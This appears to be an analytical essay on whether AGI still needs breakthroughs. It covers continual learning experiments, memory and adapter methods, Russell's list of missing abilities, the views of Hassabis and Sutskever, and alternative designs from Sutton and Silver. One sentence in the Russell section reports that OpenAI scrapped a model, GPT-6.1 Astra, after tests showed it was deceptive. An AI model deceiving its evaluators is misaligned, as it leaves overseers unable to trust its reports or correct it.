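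His reason is that the ideas in linear algebra build on each other. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. To someone who knows none of the terms, a sentence about row operations and elementary matrices is gibberish. A student learns to understand such sentences by studying the book for weeks or months while her brain changes. Sentences that meant nothing at first become easy, and she can then use them to understand harder ones.

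A transformer has much less room to build on earlier results. In ordinary attention, each layer can use only what lower layers have computed at the current position or earlier ones. If the third layer computes a representation of what a matrix is, the fourth can use it, but the second can't, even a hundred pages later. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a single pass allows at most 96 steps that each build on the last, however long the textbook is, and the next pass starts with the same weights.

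A model might get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. A commenter who debated Byrnes pointed out that the model can write down what its top layers have worked out, such as a simple explanation of a matrix, and its bottom layers can read that explanation on the next pass. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain such explanations. The model's notes are just more text, which it has to understand from scratch every time. A student can follow her own notes because she has learned while writing them, and the same notes wouldn't have helped her much at the start of the course.

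The commenter's second point was that the model doesn't really start from scratch. It stores keys and values for the earlier text, so a later token can look up an already processed representation of "matrix". The commenter saw no important difference in principle between adding to this store and changing the weights. Linear attention makes the comparison almost exact, because the grid S that summarises the earlier text changes with every token, much as training changes a grid of weights. In versions that correct an old entry before writing a new one, each token with key k and value v changes S like this:

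S ← S − β k (Sᵀk − v)ᵀ

Here β sets the size of the change. The term in brackets is the difference between what S currently returns for k and what it should return, so the update is exactly one step of gradient descent on that error. A million tokens therefore give a million small learning steps without changing the model's weights. But each S is small and can learn only a linear relationship. The lower layers also still receive the higher layers' results only through the words the model writes.

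The third reply was that RL can teach a model to take better notes. The model could learn to write analogies that suit its own lower layers, to try several explanations of the same idea, and to notice when one isn't working. Byrnes's answer about notes seems weakest here, because an explanation that a model has learned to write for itself could be much more useful to it than a textbook written for students. However, the model has to compress everything it has worked out into one token at a time. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this kind of learning, that RL is an inefficient way to teach it, and that more deliberately designed learning algorithms might be needed.

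Byrnes and the commenter also partly agree about today's agents. Byrnes thinks that somebody who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by combining familiar ideas, without learning anything new, so an agent's ability to do long software tasks is not evidence against his view. The commenter suggested that AI could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because the field already has well-developed theories to work with.

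### Experiments that come close

The dispute depends on whether a frozen model can learn a connected set of new ideas from its input and then build on them, which an experiment could establish. Byrnes wrote that nobody had run his test, but several experiments from 2026 come fairly close to it.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. Linear algebra is older than that, so such a model can't test whether it can be learned on the job, but modern programming came later. They trained a series of these vintage models and gave each one a few example Python functions, followed by problems from a standard programming test. With 100 attempts at each problem, the vintage models solved some, though far fewer than matching models trained on the modern web. Their success rose slowly but steadily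 with scale.

The correct programs were all either single lines or slight changes to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places, and it wrote the function to decode it. This required changing only a plus sign to a minus sign, but the model apparently had to understand that decoding reverses encoding. This is well short of mastering a new subject. It is also a weak test of today's agents, since talkie is small, learned from badly scanned books and never had the long RL training that teaches models to reason. The model also knew about the United Nations, so some later text had slipped into its training data.

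In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2 could discover the number zero through arithmetic. The models couldn't do it with fixed weights, whether or not they had learned language first. They improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples that included zero, and models that already knew language needed about half as many. This fits Byrnes's claim that new concepts have to enter the weights. But GPT-2 could hardly learn anything from its input, so the result may not hold for larger models.

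The best evidence that a model can learn with fixed weights comes from one that was not trained on any human language. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network of 300 million weights on sequences from randomly generated programs. Each sequence came from a new program, so the network could predict the next symbol only by inferring the program's patterns from the symbols so far. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network text from Wikipedia. At first it did no better than chance, at 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, its loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte in six languages, including Hindi, Korean and Arabic.

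A frozen network can therefore keep learning from its input for a very long time, starting from nothing. But predicting text is not the same as understanding it, and much of the improvement may come from simple statistics. The network needed 1.54 bits per byte to encode computer code, while PPMd, an ordinary compression program that tracks which characters tend to follow which, needed 1.82. The network's grasp of numbers was also approximate. After 8,192 examples, it could pick the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. Three-quarters of its layers used linear attention, so these results don't test the original transformer.

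In March 2026, Byrnes could point out that mathematicians had not seen language models come up with useful new concepts. That is hard to maintain as a general rule after October's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which used a bizarre new code. But the proof doesn't settle the linear algebra test, because the model had learned about codes, noise tests and recursive constructions in training and needed one strange new idea rather than a whole subject.

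A decisive test would use a model comparable to the leading agents in size and training, but with one modern subject left out of its training data. Researchers would test it on that subject twice, first with textbooks in its input and then after training on them. A much larger vintage model could be used to test Turing's theory of computation, which dates from 1936 and would be missing from its training data. So far, the evidence suggests that frozen models can learn more from their input than Byrnes implies, but nobody has shown one learning a deep subject this way.

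### Why do companies still teach every skill in advance?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI laboratories were buying RL environments to teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. People don't have to practise with every program they might use before they start work. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job too, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

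One of Patel's examples came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task. He made a similar argument about robots. People can learn to operate existing robots remotely with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough, and robots lack a system that can learn.

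Patel considered the objection that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than teaching it again at every company. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one workplace. Others had told him that AI companies only needed to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve continual learning. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also argued that AI companies with this plan would have no reason to teach models to make PowerPoint slides.

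The argument is weaker than it seems because it doesn't account for timing. A company that sells agents this year earns money from their Excel skills this year, even if next year's agents could pick up Excel by themselves. So the spending suggests that companies don't expect human-like learning within a year or two, but it is weak evidence about the next five years. The objection about automated research is also stronger than Patel allows. A commenter replied that agents don't have to invent continual learning unaided; if they speed up ordinary research enough, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3.

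The commenter added that a group of agents might learn even if no single agent could. Suppose thousands of copies work at different companies and report that they keep failing at some task. Other agents could build practice environments for that task, train the model and send out new weights. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies it could still learn the job sooner. The commenter accepted that this wouldn't work for a task like winning a war, which can't be tried a thousand times.

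Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would count as progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

### Notes and long inputs

The simplest remedy is to keep the agent's whole history in its input. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with oddly named tables, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. An agent that learns how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

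A strong model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its experience and once starting afresh on each question. Their measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, for example, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. These were some of the average results over six kinds of work, using models from early 2026:

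| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises when the input gets long | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories automatically | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
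| Whole history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a written playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Models with fixed weights clearly learned from experience, but even the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Most of the special memory systems did worse than simply keeping everything. Agents often kept an early mistaken belief after feedback showed it was wrong, and they hardly learned in a task about the causes of disease. Newer models may well do better.

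However, an agent can't keep a full record of its work in its input for long. If one task takes 500,000 tokens, an input of a million tokens holds the record of two tasks, which might be a few days' work for a person. After that the agent has to summarise, and the results for notepads show how much it can lose. Everything an employee learns in their first year at a company would have to fit into notes that the agent could search, read and understand afresh each time. Notes are probably good enough for names, house rules and customers' preferences, but they are less promising for skills such as recognising a macrophage, which people find hard to put into words.

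### Changing the weights while the model is in use

A cheap way to change a model is to leave its original weights alone and train a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, replaces a grid of weights W with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. A company could keep a separate addition, called an adapter, for each customer and remove it if something went wrong.

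Ordinary training of an adapter still takes many steps. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to produce the adapter directly from a document. This network was trained on many examples to predict the adapter that ordinary training would have produced, so the model can take in a document almost instantly. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because he thinks it adds information without new understanding. The adapter's small size probably also limits how much it can add, though developers could make adapters much larger.

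Google has tried building fast learning into the network. Its Titans design has a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model's weights stay fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information doesn't overwrite old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google had not tested whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, who led the work, doubted that the approach would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just made the model forget a little less.

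Continual backpropagation counters loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things. During ordinary training, some of a network's units stop contributing anything useful. The method repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to small random weights, so the network always has fresh units to learn with. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary networks got steadily worse at learning over a long series of tasks, whereas networks trained with this method kept learning. Those networks were tiny compared with language models, which may suffer less from the problem.

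The coding company Cursor has gone furthest in practice. It updates its Composer model by RL on real users' sessions, as often as every five hours, which shows that a company can keep training a model that people are already using. All users get the same new weights, so the model doesn't learn the habits of any one company.

### Which method suits which kind of change?

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions, some changed its weights, and others stored compressed versions of its input. The study tested them on new subjects, on facts that had changed, and on a slow, noisy trend. It also ran a smaller comparison on tasks in which each step depended on the agent's earlier actions.

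| What changed | What worked best | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three unrelated subjects in turn | Self-distillation, which ended at or above its starting score on all three | Rewritten instructions gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | RL, which learned some new facts without damaging old ones | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed |
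| Share prices after annual company reports | Self-distillation, with about 62% accuracy on later years | RL got worse, because the reward was mostly noise |
| An email account that the agent itself was changing | Both a written playbook and imitation of a stronger agent helped | Success was close to zero on chains of ten steps |

In self-distillation, an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher and pulls the model back towards its old behaviour while it learns new material. This protects old skills when the new task is unrelated, but makes it harder to correct old beliefs that have become false. Rewriting the model's instructions taught it new facts faster than any other method, but also made its answers about unchanged facts worse. The two methods based on compression did little harm but taught the model almost nothing new.

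The email tasks are the closest to a real job. In one, the agent had to create a label, rename it and apply it to a message. Before training, an 8-billion-weight model never completed a three-step chain. After learning to imitate a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. A playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% with its weights fixed. So the playbook and the weight changes both helped, and an agent could use both.

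Better methods may already exist, and a larger model might forget less. But no method was best in every case, which suggests that a practical system would combine several and need a way to detect what kind of change was happening.

### Breakthrough or extension?

For most office work, continual learning looks more like an extension of the present design than a breakthrough. Much of what a new employee learns can be written down in notes. Where a job needs practice and the results are easy to check, developers can already train an adapter or update the shared weights. Combining these methods at a reasonable cost is a large engineering project, but it builds on ideas that already work to some extent. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a similar possible future, in which a model writes notes, retrieves them and later trains on them, and cost is the main obstacle. It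 leaves open whether something more fundamental has to change.

If an idea is missing, it seems most likely to be about what the model should learn from. In the July study, people chose the training examples and supplied the right answers. Liu says an AI with human-level learning would have to gather its own examples from whatever happened to it, and work out what problem it was trying to solve. At work, nobody labels most decisions as right or wrong, and a project can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. The agent would therefore often have to judge its own performance, which Epoch AI's tests suggest current models do badly.

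A good solution might come from ordinary progress on better graders, or it might take a new idea about as big as the one behind the first reasoning models. Andrej Karpathy has guessed that the field is three to five big papers away from solving continual learning. If it takes several ideas of that size, that would count against the middle version of the claim as well as the strong one.

Byrnes's test is more demanding than most jobs. If AGI has to create whole new sciences with no outside help, as people have done over the centuries, then notes and small adapters may well not be enough. He expects somebody will eventually invent a true continual learning algorithm that changes weights in a purpose-built way, and he doubts that language models could pass his test by training on their own output. If he is right about both, the first AGI will need a breakthrough, though the new algorithm might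 still work by changing the weights of a transformer agent.

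## Which breakthroughs were said to be missing?

Continual learning appears on several longer lists of what AI still lacks. One of the best known is in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The book came out the year before GPT-3, so his list can now be checked against seven years of progress.

### Russell's four missing abilities

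In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract Journal interview about the book, Russell said that human-level AI was several breakthroughs away and named four kinds of system that nobody could yet build. The tests in the last column are one way to check whether a system fits his descriptions.

| Missing ability | What Russell meant | What would count as success |
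| --- | --- | --- |
| Language understanding | Real understanding, not superficial | The system acts correctly on what an unfamiliar text implies |
| Control of its own thinking | Thinking about whatever is useful for the task | It works longer on harder questions, drops dead ends and stops at the right time |
| Cumulative learning of concepts and theories | Using what it knows to learn from new information, instead of starting from scratch | It learns a concept from one explanation, keeps it, and learns the next one faster |
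| Planning with abstract actions | Reasoning over long time scales | It finds useful larger actions for itself and builds long plans out of them |

Russell considered long-range planning the most important of the four. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but he pointed out that driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about how to move. In another interview he estimated that a person has about 600 muscles and can move each perhaps ten times a second. That makes 6,000 decisions a second, or nearly 11 million in half an hour.

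Nobody could search through sequences of millions of small movements. People instead plan at many levels, from small movements of the steering wheel up to driving to work, finishing a week's project and bringing up children. If a plan has 25 steps, each made of 25 smaller ones, and so on through five levels, it covers 25^5, or about 9.8 million, of the smallest movements, but the planner never has to consider more than 25 steps at a time.

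The Next Web's 2020 review of *Human Compatible* quotes Stuart Russell calling the ability to discover larger actions, such as standing up, "the most important step needed to reach human-level AI". In his example, researchers teach a robot to stand by rewarding it for keeping its head as far from the ground as possible. This works only because a person already knows what standing up is and can design a reward for it. Russell wanted the robot to "discover for itself that standing up is a thing". Standing up is useful in many plans because an upright robot can walk, run, shake hands or see over a wall.

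In the book he wrote that the step could come at any moment, if someone put existing ideas together in the right way. In the interview he recalled that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

### How the list has fared

Language understanding has come furthest. Agents can fix a program after reading a vague complaint about it, and GPT-6 Astra could explain a part of the Unique Games proof that had puzzled a specialist. Current systems would pass most practical versions of the test. The transformer, the main idea behind this progress, was already two years old when Russell's book appeared, and researchers had also begun to train models on human preferences. The progress since then has come mostly from scale and engineering.

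In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) wrote that language systems processed thousands of times more text than any human had read, yet their understanding was "brittle and often parrot-like". That was a fair description of GPT-3. By 2026 he was still dissatisfied, but more with chatbots' judgement than with their language. He criticised their "management consulting style", in which they list superficial pros and cons that give the appearance of depth.

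Models have partly learned to control their own thinking. They learned through RL to check their work, and reasoning models now think longer about hard questions than easy ones. This required a new idea, but it ranks only as a "standard breakthrough" on Khoja and Hiscott's scale. Models are still poor at judging when to stop. Epoch AI found that they tend to accept their first attempt.

Cumulative learning is the least settled item. Results within a single project can be impressive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Shortening a proof that much probably requires replacing many special cases with general results, which is part of building a theory. But the model retains none of this unless Anthropic trains on it. Scaling has improved how models learn from their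 input, and engineers have added notes, but no new idea has yet made the learning last.

Agents now carry out long plans on computers, including some technical tasks that take a skilled person three working days. However, they learned most of their abstract actions from human writing, which is full of phrases such as "reproduce the fault" and "stand up", with explanations of when each action helps. Pretraining gave models this hierarchy of actions, and RL taught them to use it. Scale and RL therefore produced most of this ability, but on an easier problem than Russell's, because the models didn't have to discover abstract actions such as "stand up" on their own.

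The small symbol-rewriting transformer is the clearest evidence of discovery, because the shortcuts it learned through RL are abstract actions in Russell's sense. But the task was artificial, and the model needed helpful pretraining.

Physical skills are further behind, partly because people have never named or written down most of the small movements involved in folding a shirt. In a November debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by next year AI would be able to beat any game on the online games shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, much of the remaining gap could close soon, but people would still need to check whether the robots had found useful actions themselves or copied them from demonstrations.

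### Circuits and programs

According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Russell thought by February 2026 that AI's weaknesses had a single cause, which was that the field had almost exclusively trained circuits since 2012. He considered programs "massively more expressive and capable".

Addition shows what he means. A simple circuit for adding two 64-digit binary numbers has 64 copies of a small unit, one for each digit, and about 320 logic gates in total. It can't add 65-digit numbers without another unit. A program needs only a few lines, because it can add two digits, carry if necessary, move one place to the left and repeat, however long the numbers are. A learner that found the program would know how to add, while one that trained a circuit might need examples for every position.

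The point about expressiveness is weaker for current agents than for a plain network. A single pass through a transformer is like a circuit, but a model that writes out its reasoning can repeat the same operation as many times as its context window allows. It can also write an ordinary program and run it.

Russell's stronger argument is that people can learn from four or five examples what might take current systems four or five billion. Even if a transformer can represent a short general procedure, training may not find it without far more data than a person would need. In his view, developers have hidden this weakness by scaling, like someone who keeps enlarging a steam generator the size of a living room until it is a power station.

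Russell's forecasts about the field have been less accurate. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, from December 2025, he suggested that chatbots might have reached "pretty much the plateau". Two months later, Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* quoted him as saying that he had "never really bought into this scaling argument". The length of tasks AI could complete then kept doubling every few months, and its mathematics improved enormously. Chatbots had not reached a plateau, although this progress doesn't show that scale alone will reach AGI.

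In 2022 Russell also thought that over the following decade the field would probably move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole task. He expected a return to modular systems based on logic and probability, with deep learning mainly connecting them to raw perception. His forecast runs to about 2032, but so far the leading systems have moved in almost the opposite direction. The neural network does most of the reasoning and uses logical tools such as Lean to check it.

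Russell's comments in October 2026 were about safety. OpenAI had just scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive, and he told The Information, "I think it's about time" (*Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*).

### Hassabis expects one or two more

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed", according to *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of remarks by AI leaders. Tech Defused reports that he is thinking particularly of continual learning, persistent memory and long-term reasoning. He also expects foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses, to remain the core of any AGI.

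So Hassabis nearly accepts the weak version of the claim and rejects the strong one. Whether he accepts the middle version depends on how big his "big innovations" are. He names three problems but only one or two breakthroughs, so he must think that one idea could solve more than one of them or that ordinary progress will solve the rest. That seems reasonable, since a model that could safely update its weights while in use would also gain a lasting memory. He has said that DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that he bets AGI will need both.

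In June, Demis Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away. In October he told The Wall Street Journal to expect it in two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. Hassabis said he saw difficult problems, but no insurmountable ones.

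Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is more demanding than OpenAI's economic definition, so he is not getting to these dates by lowering the standard. Kanchwala reports in *It's Soon* that he also proposed an "Einstein Test". As Hassabis has described it, an AI that knew only the physics of about 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This would test cumulative learning and be much harder than most jobs.

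Some of his evidence doesn't bear directly on the missing abilities. 澎湃新闻 links the shorter forecast partly to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that he also runs. Isomorphic reports that its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier system for predicting molecular structures, on the hardest cases of a small molecule binding to a protein. The system could be very valuable for medicine, but it is specialised, so its success is little evidence of whether a general agent can remember what it learned last month.

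### Sutskever's case for more research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, thinks a more basic problem is that models generalise badly. He explained why in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*.

Sutskever was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complained. He suggested that RL might make models too single-minded. His other explanation was that companies have to choose the tasks a model is trained on in RL, and tend to base them on the tests they want it to pass. If the resulting skills don't extend far beyond those tasks, test scores will rise faster than usefulness.

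He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first student, but even more so.

Epoch AI's later tests fit this explanation fairly well. Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work, though the two had similar benchmark scores. Such a large difference would be surprising if benchmarks measured a general ability that carried over to everything else.

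Evolution could explain why people learn to see and walk quickly. But according to TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*, Sutskever argues that it can't be the only reason people learn quickly, because they also learn mathematics and coding faster and more robustly than models do, and evolution didn't prepare anyone for those.

A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 110 million by age 15, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-R1's base model. This count leaves out everything the child sees and touches. Sutskever thinks a teenager knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later part of the interview, in which Sutskever says that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual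 learning instead. He would rather build something like a "super intelligent 15-year-old" that could go out and learn a job.

He also discussed value functions, such as the second network in PPO, which predict partway through an attempt how well it will turn out. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that gave up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn at once to avoid it next time. Patel mentioned DeepSeek's doubts about making such predictions for long reasoning, and Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But he added that a model could do all the same things without a value function, only more slowly. By the definition used here, that makes a value function an engineering improvement. He considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem.

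Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He thought 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

The human example is good evidence that a better way of learning is possible, but weaker evidence that AGI needs one. If a model needs 10,000 hours of practice where a person needs 100, a thousand copies can finish in ten hours. This works for programming, where practice problems are plentiful, but not for learning one company's unwritten habits or making decisions whose results take two years to appear. Sutskever's argument is therefore most convincing for the kinds of work agents already do worst.

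His prediction about scale is hard to check. AI has become much better at mathematics since he spoke, but the leading laboratories haven't disclosed how much of the improvement came from more computing power and how much from new methods.

Outsiders can't judge Ilya Sutskever's alternative. The Decoder reports that he has ideas about how models could learn more efficiently but feels he can't discuss them freely. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $7 billion and might soon present a product. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) reports that the company wants the product to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time, which would be an attempt at continual learning. The research also seems to need a lot of hardware, since SiliconANGLE's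 *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) describes a deal to use Nvidia's chips.

### Does each gap need its own breakthrough?

The fact that AI can't do something doesn't mean it needs a breakthrough to do it. Russell was right that the systems of 2019 had only a superficial grasp of language, but he seems to have been wrong that fixing this would take another breakthrough, because the most important idea already existed and nobody had scaled it far enough.

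Several gaps can also have the same cause, so counting the items on a list can exaggerate how much is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Russell's four gaps has a 25% chance of needing a breakthrough. If the gaps are independent, the chance that none of them needs one is 0.75^4, or about 32%. If they all have one cause, then either all of them need the breakthrough or none does, and the chance that none does is 75%. A single cause doesn't necessarily support the middle version, though. If Russell is right that the whole field is training the wrong kind of object, the one missing idea could be at least as big as the transformer.

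People who expect AGI soon often complain, with some justification, that critics rewrite their lists of missing breakthroughs after every success. Russell's explanation in terms of circuits and programs is not one of his original four items, and it is hard to say what result would refute it. But later discoveries have also helped people who said that nothing was missing. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* points out that reasoning models and tool use arrived after GPT-4's release, and asks where AI would be if researchers had decided three years earlier that they needed nothing else. The fair approach is to judge both sides by what they wrote at the time, as with Russell's 2019 list.

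Defenders of such lists reply that partial success can hide a missing mechanism. A girl who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 gets full marks on the usual test, and memorising a bigger table would improve her score on a harder one. Her teacher would see steady progress, but she still couldn't work out 137 × 46. Similarly, an agent that borrows its abstract actions from human writing might seem able to invent them until it reaches a subject where nobody has named the useful ones.

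This is a good reply as long as it leads to predictions. If a mechanism really is missing, models should do much worse on problems that need an unfamiliar kind of solution, and each new field should take about as much training to learn as the last. Some of the evidence fits. RL-trained models had trouble with the least familiar of Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball problems, and companies still pay for separate practice environments for each kind of office software. The Unique Games proof is evidence against a missing mechanism, because the model could not have memorised the proof's strange new code.

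Past successes are also a biased guide to the remaining gaps, because scaling tends to close the easiest ones first. A problem that remains after several years of scaling is more likely than the earlier ones to need a new idea. Lasting learning is the best candidate for such a problem, since GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on long-term memory. Russell, Hassabis and Sutskever all consider some form of it important, despite their different views about scaling. Their agreement is good evidence that the gap is real, but much weaker evidence about how big an idea is needed to close it.

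## What other designs are being tried?

Some of the people who doubt that transformer agents will reach AGI helped invent the methods those agents use. Richard Sutton and David Silver developed much of modern RL, Yann LeCun pioneered deep neural networks, and Jerry Tworek led work on OpenAI's first reasoning models. All four have recently founded companies to try other designs. François Chollet, Steven Byrnes and Eric Drexler have proposed designs of their own. The seven object to different parts of the transformer agent, and some of them would object almost as strongly to each other's designs.

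### Learning that never stops

Sutton's main objection is to frozen weights. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, he and his former student Javed explain why they founded Oak Lab. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents that are just as complex. An agent can therefore have only a rough picture of the world, suited to the part it is in, and has to keep revising it. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they learn to over two or three years by watching their feet.

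Sutton also calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because a program that generates practice data simulates a much smaller world than the real one. Javed adds that a person still has to decide which data is worth generating. To build a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what to simulate. When the interviewers pointed out that newer self-driving companies trained mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His argument is good for driving but weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker's rules are exact. Sutton accepts that mathematics and board games are different, because people already know how each move changes the situation.

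Oak Lab's first problem is catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton considers "totally curable". In a simple network, training on one example changes each weight by

change in weight i = α_i × error × input i

Here α_i is the step size, and ordinary training gives every weight more or less the same one. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate step size for each weight. In his 1992 method, a weight's step size grows if recent corrections keep pushing the weight in the same direction, and shrinks if they cancel out. Suppose a robot has one weight that reflects how objects fall and another that reflects how slippery the floor is. After long experience, their step sizes might be 0.0001 and 0.1. If the robot slips, and the error and both inputs are 1, the first weight changes by 0.0001 and the second by 0.1, so the robot adjusts to the floor while keeping nearly all of what it learned about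 how objects fall.

The network also needs a supply of new units to learn with, which continual backpropagation provides. The rest of the design is about abstract actions. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, gives five steps. The agent constructs a feature, such as "the door is open", and sets itself the subtask of making it true. It learns a way of acting, called an option, that achieves this. It then learns a model of where the option leads, and plans with the option as if it were a single action. If this worked, it would supply the ability Russell considered most important, since nobody would have to tell the agent that opening doors is useful.

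There is little evidence so far that this design works at scale. The published experiments used tiny networks, and Sutton claims only "a vision and inklings" of how to complete the steps. Javed doubts that developers could add these algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes while it learns everything else. They would have to train a new foundation model from scratch with an unproven method, and Javed expects results to get worse before they get better. He thinks the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that.

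DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of its environment and planned with it, so Sutton overstates the novelty when he says that no AI system has done both. Javed makes the more defensible claim that no system has done both with abstractions it discovered for itself.

Neither founder rejects the present design entirely. Javed is happy with any amount of pretraining, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton calls language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers 20 or 25% of intelligence.

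### Starting without human text

Silver was another of Sutton's students and led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. Fortune (2026) reported that he had left Google DeepMind and described him as one of RL's most dogmatic proponents, who argued that only RL could produce AI that surpassed human knowledge. He founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build what he calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, summarise its method as "No pre-training. No imitation." Their firm, Sequoia, has invested in the company.

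In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton argued that a model trained on human data inherits human mistakes. An AI trained on the reasoning of people who lived thousands of years ago, for example, might attribute physical events to spirits, and it could discover the error only by running its own experiments.

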